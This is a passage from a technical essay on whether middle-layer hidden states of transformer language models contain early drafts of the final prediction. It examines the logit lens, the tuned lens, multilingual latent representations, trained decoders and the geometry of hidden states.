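where $F_L(h_l)$ is the update that the last layer computes when it receives the middle hidden state as input. This helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues give an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, reading the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, in which the lens produces no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

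Decoding fails in another way for BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, and OPT-125M, a small model Meta released the same year. In more than half of their layers, the top decoded token is often the one the model has just read.

GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M, like GPT-2, use a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens decodes whatever remains of the embedding as a prediction that the same token will occur again. This explains how the input token can rank first. It doesn't explain why this happens so persistently in BLOOM and OPT-125M but not in GPT-2, or why GPT-Neo's middle layers give neither the input nor a plausible continuation. The models must differ in some other way, such as how quickly the first layers move the hidden state away from the embedding. The lens can also fail when the two matrices are separate, as in Llama-2, where it recovers almost nothing from the lower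 half of the layers.

Even when the input token ranks first, the hidden state may still contain an early prediction. A good guess could rank second, or be encoded in a part of the hidden state that the output matrix decodes poorly. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues cite the second possibility in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) as their reason for using a trained decoder instead of the logit lens, even for GPT-2 and three other models.

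### Bias, and a bet against the lens

Belrose and colleagues also found a fault that no single example would reveal. For each vocabulary token $v$, they averaged the probability that the complete model gives it over all positions in a large sample of text, and did the same for the lens at layer $l$. Calling the two averages $\bar p(v)$ and $\bar q_l(v)$, the bias of the lens is

$$\sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2\frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_l(v)}.$$

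This bias is a KL divergence between two sets of average token probabilities. It measures whether the lens gives each token its proper share of probability overall, regardless of whether that probability falls in the right places. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept in the decoder. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens a sixteenth of their proper share, in a geometric average weighted by how much probability the complete model gives them. The outputs of the small Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Averaging over positions can reduce the divergence but never increase it, so the mean KL divergence at single positions must be at least as large as the bias.

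Belrose and colleagues use a betting argument to show why this bias matters if we read the decoded distributions as a belief that the model updates layer by layer. Suppose the lens at some layer gives a group of common words a total probability of 2% on average, but one of them comes next 10% of the time. At every position, a bettor buys a ticket, priced at the lens's probability, that pays one dollar if a word from the group comes next. The tickets cost 2 cents and pay 10 cents on average, so the bettor gains an average of 8 cents per token without reading the text. A rational forecaster wouldn't offer those prices. New evidence may move a rational belief up or down, but the forecaster can't know the direction in advance, since otherwise the belief should have moved already. The average of the later beliefs must therefore equal the earlier belief, a condition that a biased lens doesn't meet.

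The argument is sound, but it applies to the hidden state and the decoder together. The toy vocabulary from the previous section shows how the decoder alone can cause the error. On the direct route, the middle hidden state $(0.7, 1.0)$ decodes to 55% for token B. If layer 1 also subtracts $(0, 2)$ on every input and layer 2 adds it back, the final output is unchanged and the middle hidden state carries the same information, but the lens gives B only 10%. It will underrate B on every input, and a bettor could profit from that. Anyone who knew the constant could add it back before decoding and recover the 55%.

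Real models may do something similar. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a network can come to rely on the average of its later updates as a constant term. They first correct for this by adding a learned constant to the hidden state. Their full trained decoder has a much lower bias on the same hidden states, so most of the bias comes from the logit lens rather than from what the model has computed.

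That saves the weak claim but not the format part of the strong one. A defender of the format part would have to accept that the bias is real and that GPT-Neo's drafts are badly miscalibrated until the very end. This is possible, because training scores only the last layer and doesn't require the layers below it to forecast rationally. But then the sequence of drafts isn't a belief responding to evidence either. The betting test is also easy to pass. A decoder that ignored the hidden state and always returned each token's overall frequency would be almost unbiased but uninformative.

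### Depth of settling in recent models

Most of these results come from models that are several years old. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applied the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. They include Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The other three are versions of Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning texts from its own R1 models. Each model continued nine prompts, always choosing its most likely token. For each generated token, Hu recorded the settling layer, the first layer from which the lens's top token matches the final one all the way to the output. A token may rank first at an earlier layer and then lose that place, so the settling layer is an upper limit on the depth at which the token first ranks top.

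In gpt-oss-20B, 85% of tokens settled only in the last quarter of the layers, and the median token settled at the 21st of 24 layers. The share was 33% in Llama-3.1-8B and more than half in each of the other four models. Two speech models in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also show a late rise on an easier criterion, which requires only that the final top token be among the lens's top three. Qwen2.5-Omni met it 40% of the time in the middle layers and improved steadily from layer 21. Kimi-Audio never met it before layer 19, but its rate rose sharply at layer 21 and soon approached 100%.

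Hu's data don't support reading these numbers as differences between model families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B and started from its weights, yet more than half of its tokens settled in the last quarter. The two models also wrote very different text. Llama-3.1-8B, the only one of the six without further training after pre-training, fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens in a run of 2,048, while the distilled version used 311. Looping text is easy to predict, which may be why Llama-3.1-8B settled earlier. With only nine prompts, the data can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text it wrote.

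The late settling also has two possible causes. These models may work out the next token late, or they may work it out earlier in a form that the output matrix can't yet decode. The lens can't show which is happening. Hu reports that the entropy of the decoded distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, falls around the middle of the stack, before the top token settles. This suggests that the middle layers hold more than noise. Between those two points, the lens puts most of its probability on a few tokens but often ranks the wrong one first.

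### English words in the middle of Chinese tasks

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) identified some of those wrong tokens in Llama-2. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, they asked whether a model trained mostly on English uses English internally when it works in other languages. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese 0.13%. They chose 139 Chinese words that are each a single token and have a single-token English translation, so they could read the probability of either version directly from the lens. They also ran the experiments with German, French and Russian words.

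The model did three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt listed four words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word, such as the French "fleur", followed by an opening quotation mark where the Chinese should go. For "fleur", the correct next token is "花". In the repetition task, the model had to copy a word. In the cloze task, it had to fill in the word missing from a sentence that described it.

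Neither "花" nor "flower" had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. In the translation and cloze tasks, the English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and rose sharply in the last five layers. The pattern held at all three model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and preliminary results for Mistral-7B were similar. In the repetition task, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one, but with German, French and Russian words, English still came first.

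Wendler and colleagues used an untrained decoder instead of the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction. The tuned lens would learn to decode a hidden state near "flower" as "花", so the detour through English would disappear from the results.

One reading is that Llama-2 first predicts the answer in English and then translates it. The middle hidden state would then be a prediction of the wrong token. Wendler and colleagues prefer another reading, in which the middle layers represent a concept that belongs to no language but lies closer to the English word's row of $W_U$ than to the Chinese word's.

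A small example shows how this could work. Hidden states have two entries, the first for the concept of a flower and the second for the language of the answer. The vocabulary has only two tokens, "flower" with the row $(0.9, -0.4)$ and "花" with the row $(0.5, 0.8)$, and there is no normalisation. A middle hidden state of $(5, 0)$ contains the concept but nothing about language. Its logits are 4.5 and 2.5, so the lens gives "flower" 88%. If later layers add $(0, 4)$, the logits become 2.9 and 5.7, and "花" gets 94%. The lens shows a switch from English to Chinese although no state was ever in English. "Flower" scored higher at the middle layer only because its row has the larger concept component, as one would expect after training on mostly English text.

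To support this reading, Wendler and colleagues measured how closely a hidden state aligns with the rows of $W_U$. Their measure, which they call token energy, is the root of

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean over tokens } t \text{ of } \cos^2(h, w_t)}{\text{mean over pairs } s,t \text{ of } \cos^2(w_s, w_t)},$$

where $w_t$ is token $t$'s row. For the 70-billion-parameter model on the translation task, the results fall into three phases:

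| Layers | Entropy of the decoded distribution | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform guess | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

In the middle phase the lens gives confident predictions, yet the hidden state lies mostly in directions that contribute little to the logits. Wendler and colleagues interpret these directions as holding other information, such as the context and the target language, which the model discards at the end. This counts against the content part of the strong claim, but less than the middle phase's token energy of 20% suggests. The last hidden state is used only to predict the next token, since no later position takes input from it, yet its token energy is only 30%. A low token energy therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the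 state is unrelated to the prediction. The rise from 20% to 30% is more informative, and it is modest.

Two other results fit the concept reading better. English came first even when Llama-2 copied German, French and Russian words, a task that shouldn't require translation. Those languages also had fewer whole-word tokens, with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian being single tokens, compared with all of the Chinese. Where a language has no token for the whole word, an English token may be the nearest one to the concept. But Wendler and colleagues read the hidden states and didn't alter them, so their experiments can't show whether later layers need the English component to produce "花".

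*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) extended the test to Qwen2.5, Gemma3 and the Japanese model family LLM-jp-3, and found that the decoded language varies. The prompts were translation tasks and questions about particular countries, preceded by long distracting passages in English, Japanese or Chinese. For the questions about countries, Qwen2.5 leaned towards English in 33 of 35 settings. LLM-jp-3 leaned towards Japanese in nine of the ten settings with Japanese questions, but mostly towards English when the questions were in English. So English has no special status in middle layers, and the mix of languages in training probably determines which words appear there, as both readings predict.

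The paper also tested whether a model answers more accurately when the decoded language stays the same from layer to layer, and found no consistent link. For English questions with English distractors, more consistent decoding was associated with higher accuracy in LLM-jp-3 and lower accuracy in Gemma3. This is weak evidence either way, because Gemma3's consistency scores barely varied, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 got almost all the Japanese and Chinese questions wrong. The method is also rougher than that of Wendler and colleagues, who picked words that belong to only one language. The paper instead used an automatic language identifier to classify single tokens, many of which occur in several languages.

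### How far the shared code reaches

For the format part, it doesn't much matter which reading of the Llama-2 results is right, because under either one the 88% for "flower" isn't the probability that the next token is "flower". If the middle hidden state holds a concept, decoding it with the output matrix also misidentifies what the state contains. If it holds an English answer that still needs translating, the decoding identifies the content correctly, but nothing in the prompt makes an English word likely at that point.

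The format part is therefore false as a general statement about middle layers. GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M are counterexamples, and the bias in GPT-Neo lasts almost to the output. A more limited version holds. In GPT-2, layers from at least the middle of the stack upward use the last layer's code closely enough for the lens to return sensible candidates that improve with depth, which chance can't explain. In the recent models, the lens agrees reliably with the output only near the top. The contents of those models' lower layers remain an open question, because the logit lens gives the same poor result whether a prediction is missing or in a different code. Distinguishing these cases requires a decoder that can learn each layer's code.

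## Decoding middle layers with trained maps

The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) learns to translate each layer's code into the last layer's code. If a good prediction appears only after translation, that supports the weak claim and counts against the format part of the strong one. This inference holds only if the translation adds no predictions of its own, and whether it does is the main dispute about trained decoders.

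### One affine map per layer

For each layer $l$, the tuned lens has a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$. It applies them to the hidden state and then decodes the result as the logit lens would:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W_U\,N(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

A matrix plus a constant is called an affine map. The lens needs both parts because they correct different mismatches, as the toy examples from the earlier sections show. When layer 1 subtracts $(0, 2)$ on every input, setting $b = (0, 2)$ repairs the middle state. When layer 1 reverses all signs, the state $(-0.7, -1.0)$ needs a correction of $(1.4, 2.0)$, but the state $(0.3, -0.5)$ from another input needs $(-0.6, 1.0)$. No single constant can make both corrections, so the lens needs a matrix that multiplies by −1.

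In a real model, the constant stands in for the average of the later updates. The matrix compensates for drift in the directions along which hidden states vary most. It can also shrink the few very high-variance entries that Belrose and colleagues suspect distort the logit lens.

Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\big)\big],$$

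where $p$ is the final prediction and the average runs over positions in a large sample of text. The target is the model's own output, not the token that actually comes next. After "model with 175", the text continued with "billion", but GPT-2's top token was a comma. A decoder that learned from the text itself would gain by ranking "billion" first, even if GPT-2 never did. The tuned lens gains only by matching GPT-2's distribution, mistakes included.

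The map is also much smaller than a new unembedding matrix. For the largest GPT-2, it has about 2.6 million parameters per layer, compared with 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembedding matrices took longer to train and often made worse predictions. Each map starts as the identity, so it initially matches the logit lens, and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

### What the maps recover

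In the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the perplexity of the tuned lens's predictions tends to fall smoothly from layer to layer and is lower than the logit lens's at every layer. The tuned lens also decodes much better predictions from GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, on which the logit lens did badly. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens first produces sensible continuations at layer 21, while the tuned lens does so at much earlier layers, and most of the bias described in the previous section disappears.

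The pattern also appears outside transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of language model that replace attention with a recurrent memory but keep the residual stream. Perplexity again fell steadily with depth. In Mamba, which uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, even the tuned lens returned the input token in the earliest layers. Since the lens was trained to extract a prediction, its failure suggests that those layers held little of one.

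These results count against the format part, but a local version of it could still hold. Belrose and colleagues used the map for one layer of Pythia 12B to decode another layer and measured the rise in cross-entropy, which they call the transfer penalty. It was usually modest between neighbouring layers. Across pairs of layers, the penalty had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the hidden states vary together. Layers whose states vary in similar ways can therefore largely share a decoder. The penalty was higher when a map moved from a layer with a few extremely variable entries to a layer without them than in the opposite direction.

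The maps also still work after the model is trained further. On a set of conversations, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B decoded Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, about as well as Vicuna's own lens did. On general text, the divergence from the final prediction rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. The maps evidently capture a stable property of the base model's layers, though that doesn't show whether the model or the map makes the prediction.

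### Whether the map does the predicting

A trained map could sometimes predict the next token even from a hidden state that contained only the current token, because it could learn from millions of examples that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". In that case, the language model would have supplied only the current token, so the map's success wouldn't support the weak claim.

An affine map can do little beyond this kind of association. Suppose two features $x$ and $y$ each equal 1 or −1, and token S should beat token T exactly when they agree. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit of S minus the logit of T is $\alpha x + \beta y + \gamma$ for some constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. For S to win in both cases of agreement, $\alpha + \beta + \gamma$ and $-\alpha - \beta + \gamma$ must be positive, so their sum, $2\gamma$, must be positive. For T to win in both cases of disagreement,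 $\alpha - \beta + \gamma$ and $-\alpha + \beta + \gamma$ must be negative, so $2\gamma$ must also be negative, which is impossible. If the decoder gets all four cases right, the model must already have combined the two features.

The map also takes the hidden state at only one position as input, so any information it uses from earlier words must have reached that state through attention. BERT, an older transformer that fills in masked words, is a useful test case. The input token at a masked position is always the same mask symbol, so a decoder can't predict the missing word from that token.

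Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, decoded both BERT and the 48-layer GPT-2 with a simpler map. They chose a matrix $A$ that minimises the squared error

$$\sum \lVert A h_l - h_L \rVert^2$$

over 9,000 sentences, with one random position from each. This objective rewards a good copy of the last hidden state and never mentions tokens. From layer 3 of BERT's 24 layers, the decoded top word matched the model's final choice more than 25% of the time. Reading the same states directly gave almost no matches in the first ten layers. In a manual check of 50 sentences across all layers, 85.4% of the top five decoded words fitted the sentence grammatically, against 52.8% for direct reading.

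BERT isn't a next-token predictor, and its early layers may use only the words next to the gap. But those words are at other positions, so the model must have moved information from them to the gap.

In GPT-2's early layers, the map's top token matched the final one 28–45% of the time. At every layer up to 44, the map's match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of direct reading. GPT-2 was the logit lens's best case, yet even its middle layers hold better predictions than the output matrix can extract, which is telling evidence against the format part. Yom Din and colleagues' map has no constant term, so a uniform shift doesn't easily account for the gain.

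Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models a sentence-comparison task preceded by incorrectly answered examples. The accuracy of answers decoded with the tuned lens peaked at about 40–45% in an early layer, then fell to chance by the last layer. Training a map to copy the model's final predictions wouldn't be expected to make it more accurate than the model, so the better answers probably reflect something in the hidden states that later layers overrode. This favours the weak claim, but "early draft" describes these particular states poorly, because the later layers didn't refine what was there.

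### Interventions on what the lens reads

A decoder can find the right answer from features that the model ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the tuned lens, then removed the same directions from the model. The method has three steps:

1. For a direction $v$, replace the hidden state's component along $v$ with its average over many inputs. The influence of $v$ is the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after this replacement.
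2. Search for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.
3. Make the same replacements in the running model, at all positions at once, and measure how far each one moves the final prediction.

At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model, so the lens doesn't rely on features that the model doesn't use.

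The outputs of the lens and the model can be sensitive to the same direction and still respond to it differently. In a further test, Belrose and colleagues replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M with those from a different text. They then compared how the lens's output and the model's output changed. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two sets of changes in log-probability, giving more weight to tokens with higher probability under the model. If the lens's log-probabilities for three tokens change by 1, 0 and −1 and the model's by 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the measure equals 1 because the changes are proportional, even though the model's are half as large.

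The two outputs moved together more closely at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. Part of the rise with depth is unavoidable, because few updates remain near the top and the lens and the model are almost the same function there.

These tests answer the objection that the lens uses irrelevant features, but they don't show that later layers build on an early prediction, because a change at layer 18 can also reach the output matrix directly. They also don't show that the model has already computed the prediction that the lens decodes. Suppose a state records that the subject is plural and that a verb comes next. An affine map can add the two contributions and rank "are" first, though the model might not combine them until ten layers later. Later work with the Jacobian lens found that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate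 steps in this way.

Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D, and sentences to label as positive or negative. The permitted answers rise to the top of the tuned lens's ranking in the first half of the layers, and in the second half the ranking changes mostly among them. In an intervention that didn't use a lens, the researchers took the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model was processing a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one.

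The switch came at about the depth where the lens first ranks all the permitted answers above all other words. The depths also matched in GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, but not in Llama-3-8B, where the lens kept words such as "neutral" among the leading candidates. So for three models, the lens locates a real change in what the hidden state determines. The inserted state could produce the switch by carrying either a draft answer or the fact that the task is about sentiment.

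### Guesses or defaults

In the same experiments, the lens often favoured "A" in the middle layers, and in the sentiment task it favoured "positive" until nearly the last layer. These may be early predictions by the model, or they may be what the decoder returns when the state doesn't yet determine the answer.

The training objective determines what a decoder does with no information. Such a decoder must return one fixed distribution $q$ for every input. If $\bar p$ is the average of the final predictions, its expected loss is

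$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \bar p)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, q).$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q = \bar p$. The best uninformed decoder therefore returns the average output, which ranks a very common token such as "the" first. A list of common words from an early layer may show only that the decoder found no usable information there.

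This matters for the main result of Gupta and colleagues, who used tuned lenses to decode GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on passages from Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens, which make up about a quarter of the text, accounted for more than 75% of Pythia's top guesses after layer 1 but only about 33% of its final choices. Later layers changed about 80% of those early guesses, and almost every layer-1 guess that was not among the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models are "early statistical guessers" that rely on word frequencies until they have gathered enough context.

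Their explanation is that, without context, naming a common word is the best strategy. That is true, but it is equally true of the decoder. They offer three arguments that the guesses belong to the model:

- The tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the last layer does, so it doesn't favour common tokens unduly. An uninformed decoder would pass this test perfectly, because it returns exactly those averages.
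- Common tokens dominate only in early layers, although the maps for all layers train on the same loss. The default explanation predicts this too, since a decoder needs its default only where the state tells it little.
- The researchers retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers.

The retraining experiment is the best of the three, because an uninformed decoder should have stopped favouring "the". But the output matrix stayed fixed, so if its rows for common words point in similar directions, training the map to raise "of" and "a" would also raise "the". Cutting the weight of all the common tokens together would be a stricter test.

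Even at layer 1, the default can't fully explain the decoder's output. A decoder with no information would give the same top token at every position, but this one gives many different tokens. After one layer, it is most likely using the current token, perhaps with a little local context. That isn't enough to support the weak claim, so the guesses after layer 1 are poor evidence for an early prediction, whether the model or the decoder produces them.

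The same problem affects another of the paper's findings. Determiners, such as "the", first reached the top of the list at around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. The paper attributes this to easy tokens needing less computation. But if a decoder always returned "the", then "the" would rank first from the earliest layer wherever it was the final choice. The share of early guesses that later layers overturn doesn't have this flaw, because it also counts the positions where "the" was wrong.

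Answers to factual questions are better evidence because they are mostly rare words, which a decoder would not produce by default. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a single-token answer, that token first became the decoder's top prediction at about layer 15 of 32, on average. In Llama-3-8B, this happened at about layer 20. For three-token answers, such as "New York City", Pythia's averages were about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. Later tokens are easier to predict from the words before them, so word association might explain "City" after "New York", but it is a much less likely explanation for the single-token answers. A decoder that finds the right name halfway through the layers is reading information that the model put there, which is good evidence for the weak claim in the middle layers.

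### Decoders with other targets

The tuned lens always returns a prediction of the next token because it is trained only to do that. Its success therefore doesn't show that the prediction is most of what the state contains. One way to look for other content is to train decoders on different targets.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to decode tokens beyond the next one from a single hidden state. For example, the language model GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York", and they tried to recover both "New" and "York" from the hidden state at "in". Linear maps from layer 14 of 28 correctly predicted the token after next about a quarter of the time for most kinds of text. A baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens reached 20.1%.

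The researchers got much better results by training ten artificial prompt vectors, inserting the hidden state at the last of them, and running the rest of GPT-J from there. This recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer. Middle states therefore contain information about later text that is harder to recover by the last layer.

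The 48% overstates how much of the future text a hidden state explicitly encodes. The method gives the model the correct next token as input before it predicts the one after, and the remaining layers process the state further. The hidden state might supply only the topic, and GPT-J might then complete "New" with "York" by itself. All the test positions were ones where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and accuracy was far higher when it was confident. The linear maps come closer to testing what a simple decoder can read from the state. Their modest result fits what Wu and colleagues found in small models, where features for the present prediction also happened to serve later ones.

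Content that has no bearing on the answer gives a clearer test. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that accept both pictures and text, and asked questions that had to be answered in one word, such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained linear classifiers to recover facts about the image from three sources: the hidden state at the layer that worked best, the tuned lens's trajectory (the decoded logits for "Yes" and "No" at every layer), and the model's final logits.

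The results for Qwen3-VL-8B show how much each source retains. The first two columns come from computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and the last comes from photographs with questions about something other than a person.

| Source | Colour of the object in question (chance 12%) | Average error in the number of other objects (baseline 2.00) | Whether a person is present (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
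| Best hidden state | 85% | 0.60 | 94% |
| Decoded "Yes" and "No" logits at all layers | 62% | 1.13 | 75% |
| Final "Yes" and "No" logits | 14% | 1.78 | 50% |
| Top final logits, equal in number to the decoded ones | 85% | 1.27 | 73% |

The question often mentioned the colour, so the colour column partly measures whether the model retained the question. This can't explain the other two columns. The hidden state records the number of other objects and whether a person was present, although neither affects the right answer. The decoded trajectory keeps only part of this information, though the measured loss may be somewhat exaggerated because the lenses were trained on text rather than images.

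The last row complicates the comparison, because a few dozen of the final logits retain about as much information as the trajectory. With several hundred, the classifier detects a person 92% of the time, nearly as well as from the best hidden state. Much of the unrequested information therefore remains in the output, in the scores of tokens that the model is unlikely to choose. Fedzechkina and colleagues treat this mainly as a privacy risk, since someone with access to the logits could learn things about an image that are unrelated to the question.

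Finding extra information in a middle state therefore isn't enough to support the content part of the strong claim. The last hidden state also holds such information, though no later layer can use it. Some of it may remain only because nothing removed it. The content part needs evidence about what the later layers use, which a classifier's accuracy can't provide.

The erasure experiment on Pythia 410M suggests that the model draws on parts of the hidden state that the decoded prediction barely reflects, which the content part denies. It doesn't show how large those parts are. When Belrose and colleagues erased directions from the state, the model was more sensitive than the lens. Even the directions that had the least effect on the decoded prediction changed the final one by at least 0.002 bits. Each of these effects is tiny, but a hidden state in this model has 1,024 dimensions, so the effects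 could be substantial together. The experiment measured them only one at a time.

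## The size and direction of hidden states across layers

Researchers can compare a hidden state with the output by first decoding it into token probabilities. They can also compare the hidden states directly, by measuring their lengths and whether those at one position point in the same direction from layer to layer. *Gears-Level Mental Models* takes the direct approach in the only experiment it offers specifically for the strong claim.

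### One direction with 88% of the variance

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. For hidden states $h_0, \dots, h_L$ with mean $\bar h$, the first principal component is the unit vector $v$ that maximises

$$\sum_l \big(v \cdot (h_l - \bar h)\big)^2,$$

and its share of the variance is this sum divided by $\sum_l \lVert h_l - \bar h\rVert^2$. The share is 100% if all the states lie on one straight line.

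The author applied PCA to all the hidden states behind a single prediction and found one direction accounting for roughly 88% of the variance. Decoding that direction with the unembedding matrix gave the model's final prediction about 77% of the time. The strong claim predicts both results. If every hidden state were the final prediction at a different strength, the states would lie along one line, and that line would decode to the final token.

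The post doesn't name the model, though a reader commented that the plot came from the smallest GPT-2. It doesn't say how many predictions the author tested, on what texts, or whether the author subtracted the mean, as standard PCA does. It also doesn't explain how the author chose between $v$ and $-v$, which account for the same share of the variance but rank the tokens in opposite orders. A random choice would find the final token at most about half the time, so the author must have used some rule to choose the sign. If the rule was to keep whichever sign decoded better, the 77% is too high.

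### What a random walk gives

To judge the 88%, one needs to know what share a meaningless path would give. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked this out for a different purpose, which was to interpret plots of how a network's weights move during training. In their random walk, each step has a random direction with a mean of zero, and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, so the steps are almost at right angles to one another. Over $n$ steps, the variance along component $k$ is proportional to

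$$\frac{1}{1 - \cos(\pi k/n)} \approx \frac{2n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

Component $k$ accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance, since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. The first component therefore accounts for about 61% and the second for about 15%, although no step favours any direction. Each point is the sum of all the steps before it, so neighbouring points lie close together and most of the spread comes from slow movement between the two ends of the walk.

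The smallest GPT-2 has only 13 hidden states at each position, counting the embedding, and its updates needn't resemble the steps of this walk. The shares below, which are not from the paper, come from the same kind of calculation for 13 states, with the embedding as the first step.

| Updates | Share of first component, mean subtracted | Share, mean kept |
|---|---|---|
| At right angles, equal lengths | 61% | 81% |
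| At right angles, each 1.41 times as long as the last | 70% | 73% |
| At right angles, each twice as long as the last | 80% | 81% |
| At right angles, each three times as long as the last | 90% | 90% |
| Equal lengths, each with a cosine of 0.5 to one fixed direction, otherwise at right angles | 88% | 95% |

With the mean subtracted, the share rises as later updates get longer, because the last few states come to dominate the sum. Growth alone would have to be extreme to bring the share to 88%, but a moderate tendency for updates to point the same way is enough. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in a long walk with constant drift, the first component follows the direction of the drift. That direction could be the same for every text and unrelated to any token.

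A direction shared by all texts would decode to the same token every time, so it can't account for the 77%. The rest of the explanation is that the first component is a weighted sum of the hidden states, with the largest positive weights on the latest ones. In the plain random walk, the first component has a cosine of about 0.90 with the last point, whether or not one subtracts the mean. The last hidden state decodes to the final prediction by definition, so a direction this close to it will often decode to the same token, even if the lower layers contain no draft.

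High similarity between neighbouring layers is weak evidence for the same reason. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando, 2025) found that activations in the residual stream correlate strongly from one layer to the next. But a random walk also produces high similarity. Its tenth and eleventh points have a cosine of 0.95, and a point halfway along has a cosine of 0.71 with the last.

A better experiment would use only the lower half of the model's layers. It would rescale their hidden states to equal length, subtract each layer's average over many texts, and test whether the first principal component decodes to the final prediction. It would then run the same test on simulated paths whose updates have the same lengths and the same cosines with one another but otherwise random directions. If the real states did much better than the simulated ones, that would be evidence for the format part of the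 strong claim. But this experiment would be close to applying the logit lens to an average of the lower layers, so the PCA would probably add little.

### Longer vectors at later layers

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured the norm, or length, of the hidden states in a range of models. In the smallest GPT-2, the norm grew faster than exponentially with depth. In the largest, it grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in total. The first position in a text was an exception, where the norm grew very rapidly at the start. In some models from EleutherAI, the norm fell.

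Their preferred explanation, which they call a guess, involves normalisation. To erase a vector $v$ from the stream, a layer has to add $-v$, but it receives only the normalised hidden state, from which the length of $v$ can't easily be recovered. A layer can more easily write new content at a slightly larger size, which makes the old content relatively smaller. With growth of 4.5% per layer, old content falls to half its relative size in about 16 layers. The models whose norms fall don't fit this explanation well, unless they have learned to predict the scale and can cancel content.

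At that growth rate, the hidden state after layer 24 is 0.47 times as long as the one after layer 41. The 17 updates between them must therefore add up to a vector at least 0.53 times as long as the later state, which is longer than the state accumulated by layer 24. The upper layers therefore add a large amount to the hidden state, though the sum of their updates could still point in the same direction as the earlier state.

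Heimersheim and Turner also found that the updates can't be perpendicular to the stream. A perpendicular update would have to be about 30% as long as the hidden state to lengthen it by 4.5%, whereas a parallel one would need to be only 4.5% as long. The updates in the largest GPT-2 are far too short to produce the observed growth unless they correlate with the hidden state. This resembles the last row of the table, which reached 88% without reference to tokens.

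The growth does not indicate increasing confidence, because the final normalisation cancels it. The layers normalise their inputs as well, so *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that the next block depends far more on the direction of a hidden state than on its scale. Size matters mainly because it affects how far an update can turn the stream. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out, an update that can substantially rotate a short vector barely turns a long one.

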